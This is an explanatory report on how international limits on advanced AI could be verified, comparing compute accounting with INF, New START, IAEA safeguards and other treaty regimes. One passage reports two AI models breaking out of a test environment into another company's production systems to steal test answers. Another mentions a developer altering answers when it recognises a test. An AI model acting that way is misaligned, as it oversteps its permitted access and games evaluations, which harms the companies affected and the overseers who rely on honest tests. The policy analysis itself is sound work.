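# Verifying international limits on advanced AI: inspections, monitoring and crisis channels

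## What verification is for and why limits on AI would need it

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it, which includes collecting and interpreting evidence. States have verified limits on nuclear weapons, with varying success, since the 1960s. An international limit on advanced AI would commit states not to build or use certain AI systems, or to do so only on agreed terms. Such a limit would need a verifier, the state or body that does the checking, and an inspected party, the state or company being checked. Most of the technical means for checking AI are still at the research stage.

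### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. It is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run huge quantities of text, code and other data through it and adjust the weights a little at each step to bring its output closer to what they want. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it.

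Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total "compute". Data centres house thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this arithmetic, and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. It notes that by early 2025 frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

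Checking is conceivable only because of this bulk. Electricity has too many other uses for a verifier to account for all of it, and algorithms and data take up so little space that a cheat could hide them almost anywhere. Chips have fewer other uses than electricity and are harder to hide than algorithms or data, so Baker and colleagues build their scheme on compute accounting, which means showing that declared, permitted work uses up the chip-hours available. Testing the AI products on public sale would be much easier, but it would miss any model that a government or company uses in private, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test and alter its answers. Compute accounting would miss most small-scale work, however, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

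Proposals to limit advanced AI respond to several dangers, though people disagree about how likely they are. One is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In a small instance in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Another danger is misuse that causes mass casualties, above all the use of AI to help make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a commercial race to the bottom makes both dangers more acute (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026). A race between rival states is also dangerous because each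 has a reason to cut safety work for fear that the other will get ahead.

### The cooperation problem

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. In the table, A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer joint restraint (3 each) to a race (1 each). Restraining alone is the worst outcome because, as Baker and colleagues explain, the cautious state weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards that the other's systems create. Racing alone brings the lead, worth 4. Whatever B does, A scores higher by racing, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied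 the term to both AI companies and countries.

A government might fear dangerous AI enough to prefer joint restraint even to winning alone. Changing each payoff of 4 to 2 represents this preference. Neither side then wants to cheat a partner who keeps the agreement, but distrust alone can still cause a race, because A should restrain itself only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

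Verification helps in both versions. Let *p* be the probability that a verifier catches secret racing early enough for the other state to restart its own programme. A state caught cheating gets 1, the payoff of an open race. In the original table, the expected payoff from cheating an honest partner is then 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 from honest restraint once *p* exceeds one third. If A gives B only even odds of being honest, *p* has to exceed one half. In the version with the 2s, the confidence that A needs in B falls from one half to (1 − *p*)/2. With *p* at 0.8, restraint is A's better choice even if A gives B only slightly better than a one in ten chance of being honest.

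How good it has to be depends on the prize. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *p* must exceed seven ninths, about 78 percent, before cheating an honest partner stops paying. Many people in the field believe AI looks more like this case, because a state that gains a lead in AI could use its AI to extend the lead. (States also face the choice repeatedly, and the prospect of losing future cooperation adds to the price of cheating.)

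Verification cannot create a common interest. Suppose A expects to win the race, or does not believe in the danger, and so values an open race at 3 and joint restraint at 2. Getting caught then returns A to the race it wanted, so A gains by cheating even if detection is certain (*p* = 1). Inspectors can correct a government's false belief about what a rival is doing, but they cannot change what the government wants. Axios reported, for example, that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. A government with that fear may also simply want to stay ahead, and verification addresses only the fear.

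### From evidence to enforcement

People use "verification" loosely for several activities that different bodies may carry out. Suppose the owner of a data centre makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it has and what it is doing, which says that half its chips are idle. A power meter shows the building drawing close to its full load. Reading the meter is monitoring, or collecting evidence. Verification also includes comparing the reading with the declaration, ruling out a faulty meter and asking the owner to explain. It leads to a compliance judgement, in which someone with authority decides whether the facts amount to a breach. Enforcement is what the other parties then do in response, such as imposing sanctions or resuming their own programmes.

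The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to them. Verifiers can rarely be certain whether a party has complied, and Baker and colleagues suggest that 90 percent confidence might be enough. A verifier does not always need to find the forbidden object. If an inspected party refuses entry, nuclear practice allows the verifier to presume the worst, and an AI agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach.

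Good monitoring does not guarantee that the later steps will work. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a US-Soviet ban on a class of missiles, relied on inspectors and satellites for monitoring. It still collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and the treaty's commission failed to resolve the dispute, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

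### Two nuclear traditions

Writers on AI often point to "nuclear verification" as a model. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, object that the phrase covers two practices with different purposes, and that these writers tend to switch freely between the two (*Trust, but P(verify)*, September 2026).

The IAEA uses safeguards to check nuclear activity inside a state. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration with visits, samples, seals and cameras. They aim to detect in good time if anyone diverts a significant quantity of material from civilian use towards a bomb. Arms control verification applies between rival states that both have nuclear weapons and have agreed to cap, ban or stop testing some of them. It has no standard form, and Panda and McKeon place the INF Treaty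 at the intrusive extreme and the nuclear test ban's remote sensor network at the other.

Nuclear safeguards and the verification of bilateral arms control developed separately. Mayhew and colleagues trace safeguards to the founding of the IAEA in 1957, while Washington and Moscow relied for their early treaties on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that each state runs for itself. Under safeguards, a standing international body makes the finding, whereas in bilateral arms control each government has to satisfy itself that its adversary is complying.

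An AI agreement between major powers would borrow from both, which probably explains the confusion. The things to check would resemble those under safeguards: civilian facilities, mostly run by companies, doing mostly permitted work with equipment that could also do forbidden work. But the parties would be rivals that already have the technology. Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework, but they want their version to work against states determined to conceal violations, which is harder than keeping track of a cooperative company. Amodei's plan begins by giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside each AI company, which he calls the key step for making any commitment verifiable. That may well be true for an American regulator, but the Chinese government would learn little from an evaluator in San Francisco unless it had its own reasons to believe the evaluator's reports.

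Panda and McKeon write that technology has at times limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political. They expect the same for AI.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026 most of the pressure for a coordinated slowdown came from outside the leading companies. On 4 June that year the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far AI had begun to speed up AI development. In it, the company says it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if verification systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a credible pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

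The Institute acknowledged that verifying limits on AI would be difficult. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs have many other uses. Anyone who continues while others pause could take the lead. The regimes that verified past treaties took decades to build, and the Institute does not think that much time is available.

The statement records an expectation rather than a promise. It depends on tools that nobody has built, so it requires nothing of the company until they exist. The company's position has also wavered somewhat. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued strongly for slowing it. Even so, a leading developer had stated in writing that verification was the missing condition.

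Employees across the industry followed on 28 July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same incentive shown in the payoff table. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they left open what the tools should be.

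Who signed the open letter matters more than how many did. A rough tally reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the effort as companies, so it was no longer a minority cause within either firm.

### Four questions for a regime

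Any set of tools that answers the letter has to settle four things about an inspected party.

1. Is its declared activity permitted?
2. Is all of its known hardware accounted for?
3. Is it hiding anything?
4. Would detection come in time?

A company may describe its declared work falsely, for instance by passing off a training run as customer service, or describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that the rules forbid it. The verifier therefore has to establish what the chips did and then check the resulting model, data or code against the rules. It also has to rule out additional, undeclared jobs in data centres it already knows about, and search for undeclared data centres or large numbers of chips scattered across many smaller sites.

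A sensible state that wanted to cheat would choose the least closely monitored route. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, so near-perfect checks inside declared data centres achieve little if a state can secretly build another one. They also warn that several parts can fail together, with a little unaccounted-for work in known buildings and a small hidden site adding up to one large violation.

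Verification has to detect a violation early enough for the other party to respond. The time available is limited by breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and the moment it yields the forbidden result. If a frontier training run takes a few months, a cheat could start one the day after an annual inspection and finish long before the next. The other party can still respond if inspectors find the run halfway through. Once the run is over, the model is a file that someone can copy and move, and even solid proof of the breach comes after the other party has already held back alone.

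## How arms-control inspections have worked

Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to find out, as Cold War negotiators did, whether a rival's declarations were true, whether it had hidden anything and whether they would learn of it in time. How well the Cold War negotiators managed this depended a good deal on what they were checking. Inspectors could count missiles individually, but they had to weigh and sample nuclear material and accept some measurement error. Governments never agreed on routine inspections for biological weapons.

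### The INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had three years from June 1988 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side first handed over a list of its missiles and launchers, the coordinates and boundaries of every site, and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. The United States declared 846 missiles at 31 sites and the Soviet Union 1,846 at 130, according to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website. Inspectors visited all these sites in July and August 1988 and compared the lists with what they found.

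The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reports that the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, exactly the total they had declared. The match is good evidence that each side destroyed what it had declared, but it is no evidence that both sides had declared all their missiles. Much of the rest of the verification system dealt with the possibility of undeclared missiles.

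After the first count, each side could inspect 20 declared or former sites a year at short notice for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Under the inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists website, a team of up to ten people flew to an agreed airport and named the site there. The host then had nine hours to get them to it. They had 24 hours on site and were always escorted. With a few exceptions, they could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment, but could inspect anything smaller only from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera and each side kept a print. The size rule was clever because a base could keep smaller containers closed without raising suspicion that they held a missile.

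Visits to bases could not establish that a factory had stopped making missiles. This was especially hard to verify at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 resident American inspectors watched the plant's gates day and night and patrolled its perimeter, but never went inside. They weighed, measured and imaged any railcar big enough to carry an SS-20, and could have a missile canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, mainly for reciprocity, since the United States had no factory with the same ambiguity.

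The Soviet Union also planned to station the SS-25 at former SS-20 bases in sealed canisters, and American negotiators worried that some canisters might hold an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989. Their escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. From then on, inspectors measured each canister from the outside. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Even if every reading passed, inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

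A tolerance of 50 percent was enough because the instrument only had to tell one warhead from three, and it disclosed little about the warhead's design. Sandia Lab News reports that American and Russian inspectors used the same kind of detector under later treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

Satellites also helped verify compliance. For up to three years, each side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for permitted mobile missiles and move the missiles into the open. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave everything in view until twelve hours after the request.

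### New START

New START, signed in 2010, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, so inspectors had to check a large force that stayed in service and kept moving. The two governments relied mostly on a shared database. They exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons, gave every missile and heavy bomber its own identifying number, and notified each other of changes. Inspectors spot-checked this data. According to a State Department fact sheet (2010), each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

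At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as their number remained obvious, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Suppose one side had secretly loaded extra warheads onto a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles at random each year. The chance of missing every overloaded missile in the first year would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of catching at least one would be about 65 percent, rising to 88 percent after two years. A single overloaded missile among several hundred would probably escape notice for years, but it would make very little difference to the nuclear balance.

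Both governments used the system heavily. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. Some critics objected to the smaller inspection quota, down from 28 a year under START I, and to the end of gate monitoring at the Votkinsk factory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that one New START inspection could cover what had previously taken two, and that inspectors had only 35 sites to cover instead of 70. That seems a fair answer on the quota but a weaker one on Votkinsk, because spot checks at declared bases are a poor substitute for watching what leaves a factory.

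Inspections depended on the host country continuing to admit inspectors. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia barred them in August 2022, the Arms Control Association reported.

### IAEA safeguards

IAEA inspectors check a material that is legal to own. A country without nuclear weapons may hold tonnes of uranium and plutonium as long as all of it stays in peaceful use, so the inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant they calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

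MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, its books should show 110 kg. If the operator then measures 107 kg, the plant is missing 3 kg.

Where nuclear material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. In plants that handle powders and liquids it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives an expected error of 1 percent (one standard deviation) for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg. This is ten times the agency's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Compute accounting would have the same problem. An error of 1 percent across 300,000 AI chips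 would be 3,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale work.

Inspectors make up for some of this error with seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material since the last visit. For example, they can seal a reactor core after refuelling and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core, perhaps 18 months later. The glossary also lists tricks such as using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are in the building. An AI company could similarly move racks of chips between data centres.

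The agency also has to detect a diversion in time, and it bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has built and tested everything else it needs. In a letter to Iran in July 2025, the IAEA (2025) said its timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month. A well-prepared state that diverted such material the day after an inspection could therefore finish the components before the next one. The goal probably depends as much on what inspectors can manage and what states will accept as on how long conversion takes.

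Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, so that they can judge whether its declaration is complete as well as correct. By mid-2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025).

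Establishing that a whole country is hiding nothing takes a long time. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, by its own count. Yet the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency had concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 others with an additional protocol in force. The statement also says that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, and attributes this to Iran's lack of cooperation.

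### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles, a job that ended in 2023. Member states must also declare ordinary chemical plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors make routine visits to them.

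Any member can go further and demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, whether or not the site is declared. The organisation's executive council can block the request only with a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours. The host, however, has up to 108 hours after the team lands before it must let the inspectors inside the perimeter. It can then use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment, limiting inspectors to randomly chosen rooms or logging off its computers. (At a data centre, logging off the computers would defeat the purpose.)

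No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to name a site, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that the result cleared it. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the procedure has never been tested against a state that wants it to fail.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on sensors for verification. Its planned network has 321 stations. Most detect seismic waves, and the rest detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. Seismometers locate an explosion, and radioactive traces can then prove that it was nuclear. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, and a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from it about two weeks later. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections,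 but these cannot begin until it enters into force, which has not happened.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Talks on a verification protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. An article on AI and arms control in War on the Rocks, a US national security magazine, lists disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to settle, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

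### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites seven times a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections. The talks failed, and later that year the two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests. The two countries carried out more than a thousand underground tests over the following decades.

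Both proposed numbers of inspections were, according to War on the Rocks, political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept; no seismologist had calculated either one. Washington wanted more chances to catch a hidden test, while Moscow saw inspectors as potential spies. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. Better instruments can reduce the number of ambiguous events, but a government still has to decide how many of the remaining ones it can tolerate.

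A later dispute about testing went better. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratification because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. American experts favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and calculating the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet experts preferred distant seismometers, which required far less access. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's explosions, at the Nevada Test Site in August and at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September.

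Both methods had measured the same explosions, so the experts could argue about actual results. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a protocol that used both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. Something similar may be possible for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation of this kind and discusses how to develop verification methods that both countries would trust.

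### Why access is hard to grant

Moscow's suspicion of inspectors in 1963 is an example of a general problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of a rival's forces to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would both reassure the verifier and be safe for the inspected party. Often no such level exists, particularly where satellites are not enough and inspectors would have to enter sites used for both permitted and forbidden work.

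Much of the ingenuity in the missile treaties went into this problem. The neutron detector and the warhead covers both let the verifier confirm the fact it needed while hiding most other information.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two scales to assess which technologies make the problem worst. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The verifier has to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high. Control is hardest when a technology combines low distinguishability with high integration. War on the Rocks summarises their comparison of silo-based missiles with biotechnology and places AI data centres somewhere between the two. The table adds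 a rough placement for civilian nuclear fuel.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missiles | High: large, fixed and hard to mistake | Low |
| Civilian nuclear fuel | Medium: inspectors can measure enrichment | Medium: mostly confined to one industry |
| Biotechnology | Low: the same equipment makes medicines and weapons | High |
| AI data centres | High for the building, low for the work inside | High |

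An AI data centre physically resembles a missile base, so if an agreement only limits how many large data centres a country has, verifying it is fairly close to counting silos. Most proposals also limit what the chips may do, which makes verification more like inspecting a laboratory. The same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day, and a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the machine.

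A monitor checking that a training run stayed under a limit might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their network traffic and the job itself. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security work and how a leading company trains its models. The article in War on the Rocks proposes "filterability" as a design requirement, meaning that the equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and the inspected party should be able to check what information leaves the site. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can be done against a determined state. Even a long series of reports that say only "compliant" might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

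### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Possessing a banned missile is itself a violation, whereas AI chips, like uranium, are usually legal to own. 25 kg of uranium-235 will be as useful for a bomb in twenty years as it is now, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve. A limit that worked when negotiators wrote it may therefore later permit the systems it was meant to prevent.

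AI work would also be easier to hide than missiles or nuclear tests. Nine hours gave a Soviet base little time to hide a missile the size of a lorry, but it would be ample time to stop a training run and delete the records. Nuclear tests have been detected by their shock waves and by xenon in the air as far away as Canada, whereas a training run produces neither. Both sides could confirm that a missile was gone by watching it being cut up, but a copy of a deleted model may survive on a few disks somewhere else.

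Arms control could also tolerate some cheating. New START's inspectors could have missed one overloaded missile for years without making either country noticeably less safe. With AI, one hidden training run may be the whole violation, so a quota of random checks that gives a 65 percent chance of catching widespread cheating would offer little assurance.

The great powers have never accepted the comprehensive inspections that writers on AI often admire. The IAEA checks only selected facilities in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, under voluntary arrangements. The treaties these powers signed with each other rested partly on parity, since neither Washington nor Moscow expected that a few more missiles would stop the other from being able to retaliate. AI may offer no such balance. A government that expects its lead to become permanent loses something by showing a rival how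 large that lead is, even if the inspectors find no violation and every other secret stays protected.

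## Turning a commitment into rules that can be checked

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could identify banned missiles by checking them against a list and measuring them, but a promise to build no dangerous AI would give inspectors nothing to measure. Some of the industry's own proposals are almost as vague. Around the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), but nobody has a unit for measuring that.

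A checkable rule has a unit, a threshold and a test. In the rule "No party will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations", the unit is the FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶, and the test is compute accounting. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts towards the total. Suppose a developer trains one model, has it write practice problems, and trains a second model on them. If the first model's compute does not count, the developer can move much of the work out of the second run.

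The table compares six kinds of rule. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Rule | What the verifier must observe | What it misses | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute per training run | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | Dangerous models trained below the cap | High |
| Duty to declare large runs | Enough of the same records to show that no large run is missing | Small runs, and any danger in the declared ones | Moderate |
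| Halt to training, inference allowed | That no chips are changing a model's weights | Harm done with existing models | Moderate to high |
| Tests before deployment | The model, and proof that it is the one in use | Models used only in-house, and abilities the tests fail to bring out | High |
| Limit on automated AI research | What a developer's AI systems work on, and why | Forbidden research relabelled as permitted work | Very high |
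| Cap on chips | The number, type and location of chips | Everything the chips do | Low inside the data centre |

Baker and colleagues point out that for any rule on models, data or code, much of the work is identifying what a developer actually used. A cap on chips avoids this work, but it is the bluntest of the six rules.

### How long a large run takes

Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40 percent of this speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day:

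10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000. The method gives sensible answers for real models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, and says those chips are about a third as fast as their successors. These figures give a total of roughly 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

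Using more chips shortens a training run, so an inspection is less likely to take place during it. One surprise visit a year, on a random day, has a 79 percent chance of falling during the 290-day run but only an 8 percent chance of falling during the 29-day run. A state planning a violation would therefore want to use as many chips as possible, although a bigger cluster is harder to hide.

By the same arithmetic, a treaty would have to limit a country to about 7,900 chips to make a training run of 10²⁶ operations impossible within a year. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI alone had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Major powers are unlikely to accept a cap near 7,900 chips, because it would also shut down most of the AI services their citizens use. A cap in the hundreds of thousands or millions could slow an entire industry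 but would still allow many large runs a year.

### Better algorithms and old thresholds

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

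| Years from now | Operations needed | On 100,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 48 days | 480 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3 hours | 32 hours | 13 days |

After two years, the run can be done on 1,000 chips in 80 days, which is below the thousands of chips for several months that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale. After three years, a verification system designed for large data centres would have very little chance of detecting it. Breakout time also shrinks as the run gets smaller, even if nobody buys more chips.

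The table probably overstates what small runs can do. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help mostly at large scale. In one made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A cheat with only a small hidden cluster would then gain less from new algorithms than the leading companies do. Nobody outside those companies can say how much less, because they have not published the necessary measurements.

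### Whether compute still tracked danger in 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models that carry safety duties, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

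An international cap of 10²⁶ operations per run would therefore have permitted most of Anthropic's releases in a year of very fast progress. According to IT之家's article *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Kaplan thinks a developer that doesn't limit its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

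Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training. A country's total compute is still a fair guide to how fast it can advance, even though the size of its largest run no longer is. This favours rules on the total stock of chips, or on all the compute used for research, over a cap on single runs.

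### Post-training and inference

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt tasks such as writing a program, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Early compute thresholds were set mostly with pretraining in mind, since it used to take up nearly all the compute.

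That changed when developers built "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when these models and large-scale reinforcement learning took off. The publication Transformer reported that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, and cited an estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. A rule that counts only pretraining compute would miss much of the recent progress, and even one that counts all training compute would miss the gains from letting a finished model think for longer.

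Under a halt to all training, the verifier no longer needs to add up operations, but does need to tell training from inference without reading a company's code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, the chips have to exchange their proposed adjustments to the weights at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, that is about 2 terabytes, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but give each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside, enough for customers' questions and answers. They would need to visit the building and monitor the cables, but would not need to see the code.

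Reinforcement learning complicates this because the attempts a model makes during training are mostly inference, so a cheat could generate them on the permitted chips and adjust the model on a smaller hidden cluster. The groups of chips may also become too powerful. If efficiency improved sixfold a year at every scale, then after three years a single group of 128 chips could match today's 10²⁶ run in about 105 days. Scher and Thiergart expect that better algorithms and training spread across many sites will make most methods of this kind hard to defend against a determined state.

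A halt to training would also not affect models that already exist. A state could run thousands of copies of an existing model to find software vulnerabilities, or to design the next model to train when the halt ends.

### Limits on automated AI research

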